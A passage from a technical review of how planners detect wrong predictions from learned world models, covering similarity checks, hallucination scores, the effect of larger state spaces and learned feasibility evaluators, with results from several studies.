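| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Any check that uses only the resulting screen | 0.5 |
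| Classifier trained on the screen before the action | 0.796 |
| Classifier trained on both screens and the action, without a prediction | 0.833 |
| Code2World, which generates the expected screen for another model to compare | 0.870 |
| gWorld-8B, which works the same way | 0.885 |
| People (on 40 examples) | 0.958 |
| LGWM | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, asked whether the outcome fits the action | 0.988 |
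| Gemini 3.7 Flash, asked the same question | 0.995 |

LGWM rated the inserted screen as more suspect in 219 of the 222 cases. It was about as accurate as the best general-purpose models. It took 17 milliseconds per decision, whereas Code2World took more than 90 seconds just to generate a screen.

The test has a shortcut, since a classifier reached 0.796 from the earlier screen alone, evidently because some screens are more likely than others to lead to a login. The inserted screens were also very different from the real outcomes, which makes them easier to detect than a box predicted a few centimetres off. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared LGWM's prediction for the real action with its prediction for an altered one. The prediction for the real action was closer to the true outcome 89% of the time when they changed the type of action, 80% when they changed the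 target of a tap, and 62% when they only shifted the tap by 5% of the screen.

A planner could use the same comparison to detect wrong predictions. LGWM's users instead trust the prediction and treat a mismatch as a sign that something is wrong with the environment. Because the check needs the real outcome, it can only stop a bad plan after the agent has started acting on it.

### Which faults the checks detected

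None of these studies sorted wrong states into impossible, unreachable and mispredicted ones, but their set-ups usually show which kind was involved.

| Check | What it compared | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance on Wall and Cube | Last predicted state with training data | No kind reliably | Mispredicted end states |
| Nearest-neighbour distance on TwoRoom | Rendered images with training data | Images that the real environment cannot produce | A wrong action scale, which causes mispredicted states |
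| Autoencoder penalty | Every predicted state with training data | Not measured, though planning improved | Not measured |
| Lookup of similar actions in ALFWorld | Wording of the action with past actions | Not designed to detect faults | A mispredicted pickup |
| LGWM | Real outcome with the predicted one | Outcomes that did not fit the action | Many small differences between actions |

In these tests, the images from the 32-pixel copy come closest to impossible states. Distance to the training data detected them easily because their encodings differed clearly from those of real images. None of the tests include harder cases, such as an agent on a square surrounded by lava or a cube with one flipped edge.

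Similarity to the training data failed to catch mispredicted states in every case where the researchers could tell whether it worked. LGWM did much better because its score depends on the action, but it also had the real outcome to compare with.

The studies provide no evidence about unreachable states, partly because the agent can undo its moves in most of the robot and navigation tasks.

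## When does the problem grow with a richer state space?

Most of the tests so far used small worlds with one agent and a few objects. A real kitchen or website contains far more, but a state space can become richer in several ways:

- The state takes more numbers to describe, as when a robot arm gains a joint.
- The state contains more objects or facts, such as which doors are open.
- The environment has more events that the agent cannot undo.
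- The environment varies more than the training data do.

Each of these changes affects a similarity check differently. The effects of the first three are simple enough to calculate, while most of the experiments concern the last. None of the studies below varied the richness of the state while measuring how often a similarity check accepts a wrong state, so the calculations about false acceptance are untested.

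### Covering a space with training states

Suppose each state is a point in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and every point in the cube is a possible state. A similarity check with tolerance ε = 0.1 accepts a correct prediction only if some training state lies within 0.1 of it.

Each training state covers a ball of radius ε. If V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1, then N training states cover a volume of at most N·V_d·εᵈ. To cover the whole cube, this has to be at least 1, so

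N ≥ 1 / (V_d·εᵈ) = 10ᵈ / V_d

V_d never exceeds 5.3 and shrinks towards zero in high dimensions, so the number of training states must be on the order of 10ᵈ or more. The table also gives the smallest tolerance at which a million training states could cover the cube.

| Dimensions | Training states needed for ε = 0.1 | Smallest ε with a million states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | at least 32 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | at least 190,000 | 0.08 |
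| 10 | at least 3.9 billion | 0.23 |
| 20 | at least 3.9 × 10²¹ | 0.60 |

Describing the positions of three boxes on a table takes six dimensions. Each extra box adds two dimensions and multiplies the required data by roughly 100. Covering only half of the cube just halves the requirement. Someone who can't collect that much data has to either keep the tight tolerance and reject correct predictions that fall in the gaps, or loosen it and accept more wrong ones. The Lipschitz bound on prediction error needs a training pair near every state and action, so it has the same problem with the action's dimensions added.

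### When distances become alike

Distance can also become less informative in high dimensions. In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved that, under broad conditions, the distance to a point's nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest as the number of dimensions grows. In experiments on real and synthetic data, they found that this could happen with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

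The effect is easiest to see if every coordinate varies independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The squared distance between two random states is then a sum of d terms, each with mean 1/6 and variance 7/180. The sum has mean d/6 and standard deviation √(7d/180), so its relative spread is

√(7d/180) / (d/6) ≈ 1.18/√d

This is 37% for 10 dimensions, 12% for 100 and 3.7% for 1,000.

Suppose a prediction gets one coordinate wrong. The error changes the squared distance to any reference state by at most 1. With 10 dimensions, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 0.6, so the error may stand out. With 1,000 dimensions, the standard deviation is 6.2, and the error is small compared with the ordinary variation between states.

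Adding coordinates doesn't always have this effect. Copying every coordinate ten times multiplies all squared distances by ten and leaves their ratios unchanged. If the data form well-separated clusters, a state stays much closer to others in its own cluster than to the rest. In *Efficient Approximation of Nearest-Neighbor Queries over Large Databases*, Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger argue that the assumptions behind the case against high-dimensional nearest-neighbour search are too restrictive. Distances between LeWM's latent states for TwoRoom also stayed informative enough to reveal that Singh's copy of the environment was faulty.

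### A 95% match with more facts

Many states are easier to describe as a list of facts than as a point in space. Suppose a state consists of k yes-or-no facts, and a check accepts a prediction if at least 95% of its facts match the reference. Assume the reference is the correct state, which is the best case for the check.

With 10 facts, a single mismatch lowers the match to 90%, so no wrong state passes. With 20 facts, the check allows one mismatch, and 20 wrong states pass. With 100 facts, it allows up to five, and the number of wrong states that pass is

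C(100,1) + C(100,2) + C(100,3) + C(100,4) + C(100,5) = 79,375,495

where C(100,i) is the number of ways to choose i facts out of 100.

These 79 million states are a tiny share of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so a prediction made by guessing would almost never be among them. A world model's errors are usually closer to the truth than guesses. If the model gets each fact wrong independently with a fixed probability, the share of its wrong predictions that pass is as follows:

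| Facts | Mismatches allowed | Wrong states that pass | Share of wrong predictions that pass, 1% error per fact | Share that pass, 10% error per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 91% | 31% |
| 100 | 5 | about 79 million | 99.9% | 6% |

With many facts, the 95% rule mostly tests whether the model's error rate is below 5%. It becomes good at rejecting a bad model's predictions but almost useless for finding a good model's mistakes. A single wrong fact, such as whether a door is locked, can still ruin a plan.

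Requiring an exact match closes this gap, but in practice the reference is usually a set of training states rather than the correct answer. An exact-match rule then rejects every valid state that isn't in the data. If all combinations of 20 facts are valid, a million different training states include 95% of them. With 100 facts, a million states include fewer than one in 10²⁴.

Allowing a fixed number of mismatches, m, is a compromise that slows the growth in the number of wrong states that pass. Under the 95% rule, that number grows exponentially with the number of facts k, roughly as 2 to the power 0.29k. With m fixed, it grows only as kᵐ/m!. For 100 facts, 100 wrong states pass with one mismatch allowed and 5,050 with two. With an error rate of 1% per fact, the one-mismatch rule would still accept 58% of wrong predictions at k = 100, because most of them contain only one error. The rule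 also does little for coverage, since each training state covers only 101 of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

### More events that the agent cannot undo

Irreversible events, such as picking up a sword, add unreachable states. A target is unreachable if one of these events has happened in the current state but not in the target. A check on the predicted state alone cannot detect this, because reachability also depends on the current state.

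If the current state and the target are chosen at random, with every combination of e events equally likely, the agent can reach the target with probability (3/4)ᵉ. This is because each event has four possible combinations of "now" and "target", and only one makes the target unreachable.

| Irreversible events | Random targets that are unreachable |
|---|---|
| 2 | 44% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 94% |
| 20 | 99.7% |

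The first row matches the sword and shield in Zhao and colleagues' grid world, where 7 of the 16 pairs of classes are unreachable.

Generators don't usually pick targets at random, and one that copies all completed events into its proposals would avoid the problem. If the events can only happen in one fixed order, there are e + 1 stages, and the share of unreachable targets is e/(2(e + 1)), which is always below half. Features the agent can change back, such as a light switch, don't raise the share.

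### Hallucination where the data are thin

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) argue that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks, from balancing a pendulum to playing Atari games, and held out ten more to test it in unfamiliar environments. Unlike DINO-WM, this model generates video. Its predictor (the "dynamics model") outputs latent states, and a decoder turns each one into an image.

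Hansen and Wang describe three ways such a model fails. In a perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder misrepresent an image before the model predicts anything. For example, they may reconstruct an unfamiliar maze with the agent and goal in the right places but the walls of a maze from the training data. In an action-marginalized hallucination, the predicted future barely depends on the action. In a scene-diverging hallucination, something physically implausible happens during the rollout, such as a Pong ball jumping back into play after a point.

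The maze example is especially difficult for similarity checks. The model has replaced an unfamiliar maze with a familiar one, so the reconstructed image would closely match the training images. A route planned through the familiar maze may run into a wall in the real one.

To detect hallucinations, they compute three scores from the model itself, without true outcomes or further training:

- The re-encoding residual, ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖, measures how far a predicted latent state moves when the model decodes it into an image and encodes that image again.
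- Flow instability measures how much the model's estimate of the next state keeps changing during the last half of the steps in which it refines random noise into a prediction.
- Inter-seed variance measures how much predictions disagree when they start from different random noise.

All three scores rise in busy scenes, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the typical change from one frame to the next. On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each score had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with rollout quality.

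They also tested whether the scores identify tasks the model does badly on. They counted actions as ignored if shuffling them between sequences raised the prediction error by no more than 10%, and a scene as divergent if the rollout was no more accurate than repeating the last real frame. The table gives the AUROC for each label.

| Score | Actions ignored | Scene divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
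| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Flow instability, not divided by motion | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Nearest-neighbour distance did far better here than on Wall and Cube, where it was no better than chance. But the Wall and Cube tests compared plans that CEM had selected for the same task, whereas Hansen and Wang compared whole tasks on recorded data. A score can show that a model is bad at one game without showing which state in a plan is wrong.

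The amount of motion predicted scene divergence almost as well as the three scores did. The label may partly explain this, since it is hard to predict a frame more accurately than by repeating an earlier one in a task where little moves. Dividing by motion may therefore account for some of the scores' success.

The number of training frames was barely better than chance as a predictor. This does not necessarily contradict the coverage explanation, because a pendulum that always looks much the same needs fewer frames than a game with many rooms. Hansen and Wang's maps of four tasks support that explanation more directly. They show the re-encoding residual rising at the edges of the region that the training data cover.

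### Which extra data helped

Hansen and Wang also tested whether changing the data would reduce the errors. The 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the training frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. They trained both parts of the model for another 30,000 steps each, drawing equally from every task. Rollout accuracy improved by 0.88 decibels. The model also became more sensitive to actions, as the ratio of its error with shuffled actions to its error with the correct ones rose by 0.29. In a comparison run, they trained the dynamics model for the same number of extra steps with the original sampling, and the ratio rose by only 0.02, so the greater sensitivity came from the balanced sampling and not from longer training.

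For the ten unfamiliar tasks, the model was fine-tuned on 50 recorded episodes per task. Each version of the model was trained on episodes in which the agent had behaved differently, and CEM then planned with each version. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions without a model scored 0.118.

| Behaviour in the new episodes | Rollout accuracy compared with a repeated frame | Planning score |
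|---|---|---|
| No new episodes | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Seeking states with a high re-encoding residual | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

Adding random episodes made the predictions much more accurate, but the planning score fell below that of the model without new data. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so the fall may be partly chance. Random behaviour may also rarely reach the states that matter for the task. Using the re-encoding residual, the agent found more useful data without an expert or a human player.

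### Actions that the data rarely contain

A dataset can cover every state and still leave out most of what the agent could do there. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, study this gap in a system simple enough to analyse exactly:

zₜ₊₁ = A·zₜ + B·aₜ + noise

Suppose the state and the action are single numbers, A and B are both 0.5, and the recorded action always equals the current state. The correct rule, "half the state plus half the action", then fits the data no better than "the next state equals the current state" or "the next state equals the action". The three rules disagree when a planner tries an action that differs from the current state. In state 1 with action −1, the correct rule predicts 0, while the other two predict 1 and −1. All three predictions may be ordinary states from the training data, so a similarity check would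 have no basis for rejecting the wrong ones.

A little variation in the recorded actions makes the correct rule identifiable in principle, but errors can remain large. Suppose that actions deviate from the usual one with standard deviation σ and that the model misjudges the effect of a deviation by a factor e. Its mean squared error from this mistake is e²σ² on the training data, but e² on actions that deviate with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio between the two is

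e² / (e²σ²) = 1/σ²

With σ = 0.1, the error on the planner's actions is 100 times the error on the data. Zhang and colleagues prove that a flexible enough model can contain a predictor with this ratio, but training won't necessarily produce it. If an action has several components, the one that varies least determines the ratio. For example, if demonstrators almost never twisted a robot's wrist, the model may predict wrist movements badly even if they used every other joint freely.

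The experiments kept the overall spread of actions constant and changed only how much the action varied in a given state. With no such variation, the model predicted the results of the recorded actions accurately and those of other actions badly. A planner then used each model to choose from the same list of action sequences. As variation increased, the average distance from the goal fell sharply, almost to zero, for all four ways of turning latent states into observations. The experiments used the same kind of linear system as the theory, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a task with contacts or doors.

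### Language models that track more facts

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, varied the size of the state directly by giving a language agent 5, 10, 20 or 40 things to track. The agent keeps a structured record of the world and updates it after each action, while a simulator stores the true state. In the main task, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers. In the other two tasks, it finds its way through locked doors or calls software tools in the right order. Song and Cai also varied how many conditions each action depends on, and ran the main task 100 times for each combination of state size and number of conditions.

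Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the main task every time with 5 things to track, less often with 10, and never with 20 or more. A finer scan found that its success rate dropped at about 14, compared with 19 for GPT-4o-mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama-3 70B. Song and Cai conclude that stronger models fail later, but GPT-4o-mini failed later than GPT-4o.

A constant error rate would not produce such a steep drop. If the agent erred independently on each thing at a fixed rate, a success rate of 97% with 5 things would imply 0.97⁴, or about 89%, with 20. The actual success rate was zero, so the agent must have made more errors per thing as the state grew, or the larger tasks must have been harder in some other way, perhaps because they needed more of the 40 steps allowed. The drop is also steep partly because Song and Cai chose a main task on which success fell by at least 20 percentage points in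 pilot runs. Success in the other two tasks also fell as the state grew.

Near the drop, the agent's record of the state usually became inaccurate before the agent took an invalid action. In 71% to 78% of the failed runs compared, the record fell below 50% agreement with the true state before the first invalid action. The invalid action came first in at most 3%. On average, the record matched 79% to 88% of the true state three steps before the first invalid action, and 37% to 46% by the time of that action. A check requiring a 95% match with the true state would therefore have caught the typical failure at least three steps early, but the agent has no true state to compare with outside a simulator.

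### More facts or more steps?

Larger tasks often need longer plans, which makes it hard to tell whether the size of the task or the length of the plan causes the errors. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested 12 language models on puzzles that require reordering a list by swapping neighbouring elements. The models wrote down the list after every swap. Accuracy fell to 50% when the shortest solution had between 19 and 31 swaps, depending on the model. GPT-4o solved 87.5% of the puzzles that needed up to 10 swaps and 6.6% of those that needed more than 50.

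Guo and colleagues also compared the lists that the models wrote with the lists that their swaps produced. The Jaccard similarity between the two sets was 0.83 for solutions of 5 swaps, 0.23 for 30 and 0.04 for 50. Every ordering of the list is possible and reachable, so these errors are all mispredicted states. They can also look nearly right, because exchanging two elements of a 16-element list leaves the other 14, or 88%, in the correct place.

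The longer solutions mostly came from longer lists, so this puzzle can't separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the size of the state. Another task in the paper can, because the model follows a simple machine with only 4, 8 or 16 possible states. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 50% at a depth of 21 on the machine task and 22 on the lists, even though a 16-element list has about 21 trillion possible orderings. The tasks differ in other ways, but a long chain of steps was clearly enough to cause the decline even when the state stayed small.

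Their fitted error model has the same implication. It puts GPT-4o's error rate at step d at 0.02 + 0.001·d, so that the chance of getting n steps right is at most about

exp(−0.02n − 0.0005n²)

The formula gives 35% for 30 steps, and GPT-4o scored 34%. It has no term for the size of the state. But Guo and colleagues fitted the formula to the same results, so the agreement is not an independent test.

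Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may cope with larger states and longer chains.

### When the growth does not follow

Coverage depends on the number of dimensions in which the data vary. DINO-WM uses about 75,000 numbers per image, but if only the agent moves, two coordinates determine the whole image. The latent states then lie on a two-dimensional surface, and the number of samples needed to cover it to within a distance ε grows as 1/ε², however many numbers the encoder outputs. The extra dimensions can even help a similarity check, because a random error in the latent vector almost always points off the surface and away from real states. But an error that moves the agent into the wrong room stays on the surface, so the check can miss it.

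A model can also avoid much of the growth by predicting objects separately. The positions of eight boxes have 16 dimensions, which would take at least 4 × 10¹⁶ samples to cover at ε = 0.1. If all boxes follow the same rules and only affect each other in pairs, the model can learn from pairs. The positions of two boxes have four dimensions, which take at least about 2,000 samples to cover, and each scene of eight boxes contains 28 pairs. Adding a ninth box would not raise this minimum. The pairwise assumption fails when the robot pushes a row of boxes at once, because the outcome then depends on more than two of them.

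Checking objects one at a time has a similar advantage, because 99 correct facts can no longer mask one wrong one. But it misses impossible combinations, such as two boxes that are each in a normal position but occupy the same space.

The problem need not grow if the data grow with the environment. Hansen and Wang's encoder and decoder reconstructed images from familiar tasks with an accuracy of 38.3 decibels, but only 17.3 on the ten unfamiliar ones. They also tested Wan 2.1 VAE, an existing encoder and decoder trained on far more data, which scored 36.5 and 36.6 on the same two groups. However, accurate images only address perceptual hallucinations. To predict what an action will do in a new environment, the model still needs data in which an agent has tried similar actions.

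## Can a planner learn which intermediate states are real and reachable?

A planner can train a network to judge whether a predicted state is real and reachable, instead of comparing the state with stored examples. The network may accept correct states that no stored example resembles, so it depends less on having examples from the whole state space. But it also has to learn what to reject, and recorded data contain no examples of impossible states or rule-breaking moves because the environment never produces them. The methods below differ mainly in where they get such examples.

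### Sharp images of impossible puzzles

*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) describes Latplan, a system that learns to solve puzzles from pairs of images showing the puzzle before and after a move. One of these puzzles is the 8-puzzle, in which eight tiles slide around a 3 × 3 grid. An encoder turns each image into a string of bits, and a decoder turns the bits back into an image. Another network sorts the recorded moves into at most 128 types and learns how each type changes the bits. To plan, Latplan applies every type of move to the current state and searches through the results.

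In one example this gave 98 candidate next states, although the 8-puzzle never allows more than four moves. The wrong candidates included puzzles with the same tile twice and moves that swapped three tiles at once.

To train a classifier that rejects impossible puzzles, Asai and Fukunaga generated examples by decoding random strings of bits. Many of the images were blurry, so the classifier might have learned only to reject blur. They therefore encoded and decoded each image several more times. Because they had trained the encoder and decoder to remove noise, this sharpened the images, but they still showed impossible puzzles, such as one with two 1-tiles.

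Such images would also pass a test like Hansen and Wang's re-encoding residual, because a state that stays the same when the model decodes and re-encodes it has a residual of zero, however many 1-tiles it contains. Latplan applies a strict version of this test during its search, but the test can't remove sharp images of impossible puzzles.

Asai and Fukunaga trained one classifier to judge single states and another to judge moves between states. For the move classifier, the recorded moves were the valid examples, and Latplan's own candidates were a mixed set that might contain valid and invalid moves. They used a training method designed for data with known positives but no known negatives. This table gives the share of wrong cases that each classifier accepted.

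| 8-puzzle tiles | Impossible states | All invalid moves | Invalid moves to a real state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | under 0.01% | 15% | 6% |
| Photo of a mandrill | under 0.01% | 17% | 3% |
| Photo of a spider | under 0.01% | 18% | 5% |

The state classifier was almost perfect, but judging moves was harder. If the move classifier alone had filtered the 98 candidates, it would have let through about 14 wrong ones (15% of at least 94) and at most four correct ones. The state classifier removes many of those wrong candidates, but it can't remove a wrong move that ends in a real state.

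With both classifiers, Latplan solved 72 to 100 of 100 problems that were seven random moves from the goal, depending on the puzzle. With 14 random moves, it solved 6 to 75. It timed out on the rest because the planner had to run several networks for every candidate.

### A similarity check that worked

Takata and Fukunaga (2023), in *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning*, later got good results from Latplan with a similarity check and no new classifier. They decoded each state that the search considered into an image and counted how many pixels fell into each of ten brightness ranges. The search favoured states whose counts were close to the goal image's. Sliding a tile leaves these counts unchanged, while replacing it with a copy of another tile usually changes them.

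The table gives the number of valid plans for 20 problems, using the same search algorithm (A*) with and without the brightness score.

| Puzzle | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle with digits | 9 | 20 |
| Towers of Hanoi, four disks and four towers | 1 | 19 |
| 15-puzzle with a photo | 15 | 20 |

The check worked because it measured something that every legal move leaves unchanged. It doesn't suit LightsOut, a puzzle in which each move switches several lights on or off, because a correct state can have a very different brightness count from the goal. Preliminary attempts to measure similarity between the latent states themselves failed.

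Even in the 8-puzzle, the brightness count can't detect every wrong state. Swapping two tiles doesn't change the count, but no sequence of slides can swap two tiles and return all the others to their places. The swapped puzzle therefore gets a perfect score even though it is unreachable. All 20 plans were valid, so Latplan's model evidently didn't make this mistake often enough to affect them.

Better training could also have solved the problem. Takata and Fukunaga trained 60 versions of the model with different settings, and with three of them, ordinary search found a valid plan of the shortest possible length for all 20 problems. But finding those settings requires a way to tell valid plans from invalid ones. The brightness score avoids this requirement but is slow, averaging 8.3 hours per problem on the 15-puzzle.

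### Scoring the step between two states

Hallucinative Topological Memory (HTM) evaluates pairs of states instead of single ones. Liu, Kurutach and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Hallucinative Topological Memory for Zero-Shot Visual Planning* on tasks such as moving a block around an obstacle new to the planner. HTM generates images of the block in many positions, scores every pair by how easily the second image could follow the first, and finds the best path through the resulting graph.

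Its predecessor, semi-parametric topological memory (SPTM), already used a learned score. SPTM's classifier treats two recorded images as connected if they are close together in time and as unconnected if they are far apart. This gives wrong labels when a robot moves at random, because the robot may return to almost the same position much later. The classifier also gets no training on pairs whose separation in time falls between these two ranges.

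Liu and colleagues instead trained a network to pick the image that really came next from a set of random images of the same environment. They also included generated images among the wrong answers, which made the scores for generated images more consistent. For latent states z and z′, the score is

f(z′, z) = exp(z′ᵀ W z)

where W is a learned matrix. Unlike a distance, this score can differ between the two directions. It can therefore represent a move that the agent can't undo, such as picking up a sword, whereas a distance has to treat picking it up and putting it down alike.

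For a fair comparison, both methods used the same image generator. Five people rated whether each step in a plan could be done in a single action, from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). The evaluation also included 20 tasks per obstacle type.

| Obstacle and score | Steps rated possible | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Simple wall, SPTM | 0.00 | 55% |
| Simple wall, HTM | 0.88 | 95% |
| Three-part wall, SPTM | 0.00 | 30% |
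| Three-part wall, HTM | 0.96 | 100% |

SPTM's plans showed the block jumping across the wall or splitting in two. SPTM still solved some tasks, probably because the controller kept replanning from the block's real position. The raters saw only five plans per method and task, but the difference is large.

### A verifier for subgoals

The planner that Czechowski and colleagues built for the Rubik's cube tests every subgoal by searching for moves that reach it, which takes time. *Fast and Precise* (Zawalski, Tyrolski and colleagues, 2022) added a verifier network that predicts whether this search would succeed. The planner accepts a subgoal if the verifier's score is high, rejects it if the score is low, and still searches for moves if the score is in between.

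To train the verifier, they ran the planner without it and recorded which subgoals the move-by-move policy reached, so the examples to reject were the generator's own bad proposals. Each budget in this table is the number of states the planner could examine with its networks.

| Task | Budget | Solved without verifier | Solved with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs of inequalities | 50 | 51.5% | 59.0% |
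| Proofs of inequalities | 1,000 | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Sokoban | 100 | 63.4% | 72.2% |

Each result covers 1,000 problems, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The verifier helped when the budget was small but made no real difference to the proofs when the budget was large. We would expect this from a component that mainly saves computation, because without it the planner tests every subgoal anyway.

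Those tests use the exact rules of each puzzle to label the training data and to settle doubtful cases. A planner that has only a learned world model can't label its subgoals this way, because the model may predict that an unreachable one is reachable.

### Learning how many steps a target takes

The feasibility evaluator of Zhao and colleagues learns from the agent's ordinary experience instead. It is a small network that runs alongside an existing agent and estimates D(s, g), the number of steps the agent needs to get from state s to target g. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, the evaluator updates its estimate:

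D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

If s′ is the target, D(s′, g) is 0. If the episode ends at s′ without reaching the target, D(s′, g) is infinite.

Suppose the target is two squares to the right. A move into the target sets the distance from the neighbouring square to 1, and a move into that square then sets the distance from the agent's position to 2. If the target is impossible, no move ever ends there, so no estimate is ever computed from the target's distance of 0. An evaluator that starts with an estimate of 3 everywhere raises it to 4, then 5, and so on. No finite number satisfies D = 1 + D, so the estimate keeps growing without anyone having to label the target as impossible.

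The evaluator learns a histogram of possible step counts. Adding up the first τ bars gives the feasibility of reaching a state within τ steps, so the same network can evaluate both single predicted states and distant subgoals.

In the experiments, the histogram had 16 bars, and the last one covered every target too far away to count. Opposite corners of a 12 × 12 grid are 22 moves apart, so a reachable target can fall in the same bar as an impossible one. This is less of a problem for a planner that can choose a nearer subgoal.

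Each agent uses the estimates differently. In Skipper, a low feasibility estimate removes the link to a bad subgoal from the planning graph. In LEAP, a bad subgoal makes the whole sequence look very long, so the search drops that sequence. Dyna skips an update if the evaluator estimates less than a 5% chance of reaching the predicted state in one step. This threshold also rejects real outcomes that happen less than 5% of the time.

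The evaluator may still accept mispredicted states, because feasibility depends on the agent's policy and not on the planned action. Suppose a shield is on the square to the agent's right, and the model wrongly predicts that the agent will get it by moving up. If the policy moves right a quarter of the time, the predicted state has a one-step feasibility of 25%, well above the threshold. To reject it, the evaluator would have to consider the planned action.

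### Why reached targets are not enough

The update rule works only for the kinds of target that appear in training. Hindsight relabelling is a common way to choose these targets. It takes a recorded move and treats a state from the same episode as if it had been the target. The agent reached all of these states, so the evaluator never trains on an impossible target.

The network's estimate for an impossible target then depends on how it generalizes. A grid with the agent on a square surrounded by lava looks much like one with the agent two squares away on safe ground. The network may therefore estimate a short distance between them, the same mistake a similarity check would make.

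Hindsight relabelling also leaves out many unreachable targets, even if those states appear elsewhere in the data. In an episode where the agent picks up the sword first, it never holds only the shield, so relabelling never pairs a state in which it holds only the sword with a target in which it holds only the shield. If the method uses only later states as targets, every target in training is reachable from the state it is paired with.

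Zhao and colleagues correct this with two more sources of targets. GENERATE takes targets from the agent's own generator during training, which trains the evaluator on the same kinds of impossible state that it will have to reject later. PERTASK takes targets from other episodes in the same grid. It can pair a sword-only state from one episode with a shield-only target from another, and the update rule then raises the estimated distance between them.

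Neither strategy is enough alone. PERTASK uses only states the agent has visited, so it never supplies an impossible one. GENERATE covers only the unreachable states the generator proposes, and running the generator during training takes extra computation. Nearby reachable targets matter most for planning, and the same episode is the best source of those. The standard mix therefore takes half of the targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes and a quarter from the generator.

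A generated target may also be a real state that the agent has never visited. No recorded move ends there either, so the update rule alone treats it as impossible. The network can learn that it is reachable only by generalizing from similar targets. In the experiments, generated targets seemed to worsen Skipper's distance estimates for reachable states, but they greatly improved LEAP's.

### What the evaluator changed

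Zhao and colleagues ran eight sets of experiments with 20 random seeds each. They used SwordShieldMonster and RandDistShift, which has no items and no unreachable states. In the main Skipper experiment, they trained agents for 1.5 million steps on 50 grids, then tested them on 80 new grids, some with less lava than the training grids and some with more.

About 3% of the generator's proposals in SwordShieldMonster were impossible and about 5% were unreachable. If proposals were independent, about 22% of three-subgoal chains would contain at least one impossible or unreachable subgoal. LEAP failed so often on the 12 × 12 version that the researchers tested it on an 8 × 8 grid instead. They also limited it to three subgoals per plan because longer chains made the plans worse.

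The evaluator made Skipper and LEAP choose fewer hallucinated subgoals in both worlds, and both agents did better on new grids. Skipper improved less in RandDistShift, where it already performed well without the evaluator, than in SwordShieldMonster. LEAP improved more in RandDistShift.

Changing the mix of training targets mostly had the expected effects. Skipper chose impossible subgoals less often when its evaluator trained on more generated targets, and unreachable subgoals less often when the evaluator trained on more targets from other episodes. On new SwordShieldMonster grids, where unreachable states are the main difficulty, Skipper did best with no generated targets. In RandDistShift, it did best with the largest share of generated targets.

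LEAP was an exception in SwordShieldMonster, where it performed best with generated targets and none from other episodes. Mixes that included targets from other episodes led to fewer unreachable subgoals but worse performance. Zhao and colleagues think this is because generated targets also improved LEAP's distance estimates for reachable states. Some of the evaluator's benefit may therefore come from better distance estimates overall, not from rejecting hallucinations.

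Skipper and LEAP also had their own distance or discount estimates before the researchers added the evaluator. Those estimates were often wrong for hallucinated targets, so a learned check was not enough without suitable training targets.

For Dyna, the researchers measured performance on the training grids. Skipping suspicious updates brought its value estimates closer to the correct ones and significantly improved its performance in both worlds. An earlier study had shown a similar benefit when a program with access to the true rules rejected the bad updates. Here the researchers used a learned evaluator instead.

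The experiments did not compare the evaluator with a nearest-neighbour check, so they don't show how much it improves on one. The worlds were also very small. A 12 × 12 grid with four combinations of items has at most 576 states, so the 50 training grids have at most 28,800 in total. With 1.5 million steps, Skipper could visit each state about 50 times on average, and training episodes could start from any state in which the game was still running. A robot can't explore its environment nearly as thoroughly, so its evaluator would have to rely much more on generalization.

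### When does a target count as reached?

In most of the grid-world experiments, the agent counted as having reached a target only if its state was identical to the target. In latent space, this rule needs a tolerance, which makes it a similarity check.

This changes what the evaluator estimates. If any state within ε of the target counts as reaching it, the target becomes a set of states. Zhao and colleagues prove that removing every impossible and unreachable state from such a set leaves its feasibility unchanged:

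feasibility of the target = probability of reaching any real state within ε of it

An impossible state therefore gets a high score if the agent can reach a real state close enough to it. If the latent space places a cube with one flipped edge within ε of the solved cube, the evaluator would score both about equally. The high score is harmless if reaching the nearby real state serves the plan just as well, but a cube with one flipped edge can never be solved.

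The evaluator still tests more than a nearest-neighbour check does, because the agent must be able to reach the nearby state from its current one. For example, an agent that already holds the sword can't get within ε of a state with the sword on the floor, provided the sword's position changes the latent state by more than ε.

In two of the eight experiments, Zhao and colleagues tested a tolerance by counting a target as reached if the agent came within one square of it. The evaluator's estimates still converged towards the true values, but those values had changed because they now referred to reaching any of up to five squares.

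When they adapted the evaluator to DreamerV2, which trains on imagined rollouts, they used a rule that compares two pairs of latent states:

(current state, real next state) and (current state, predicted next state)

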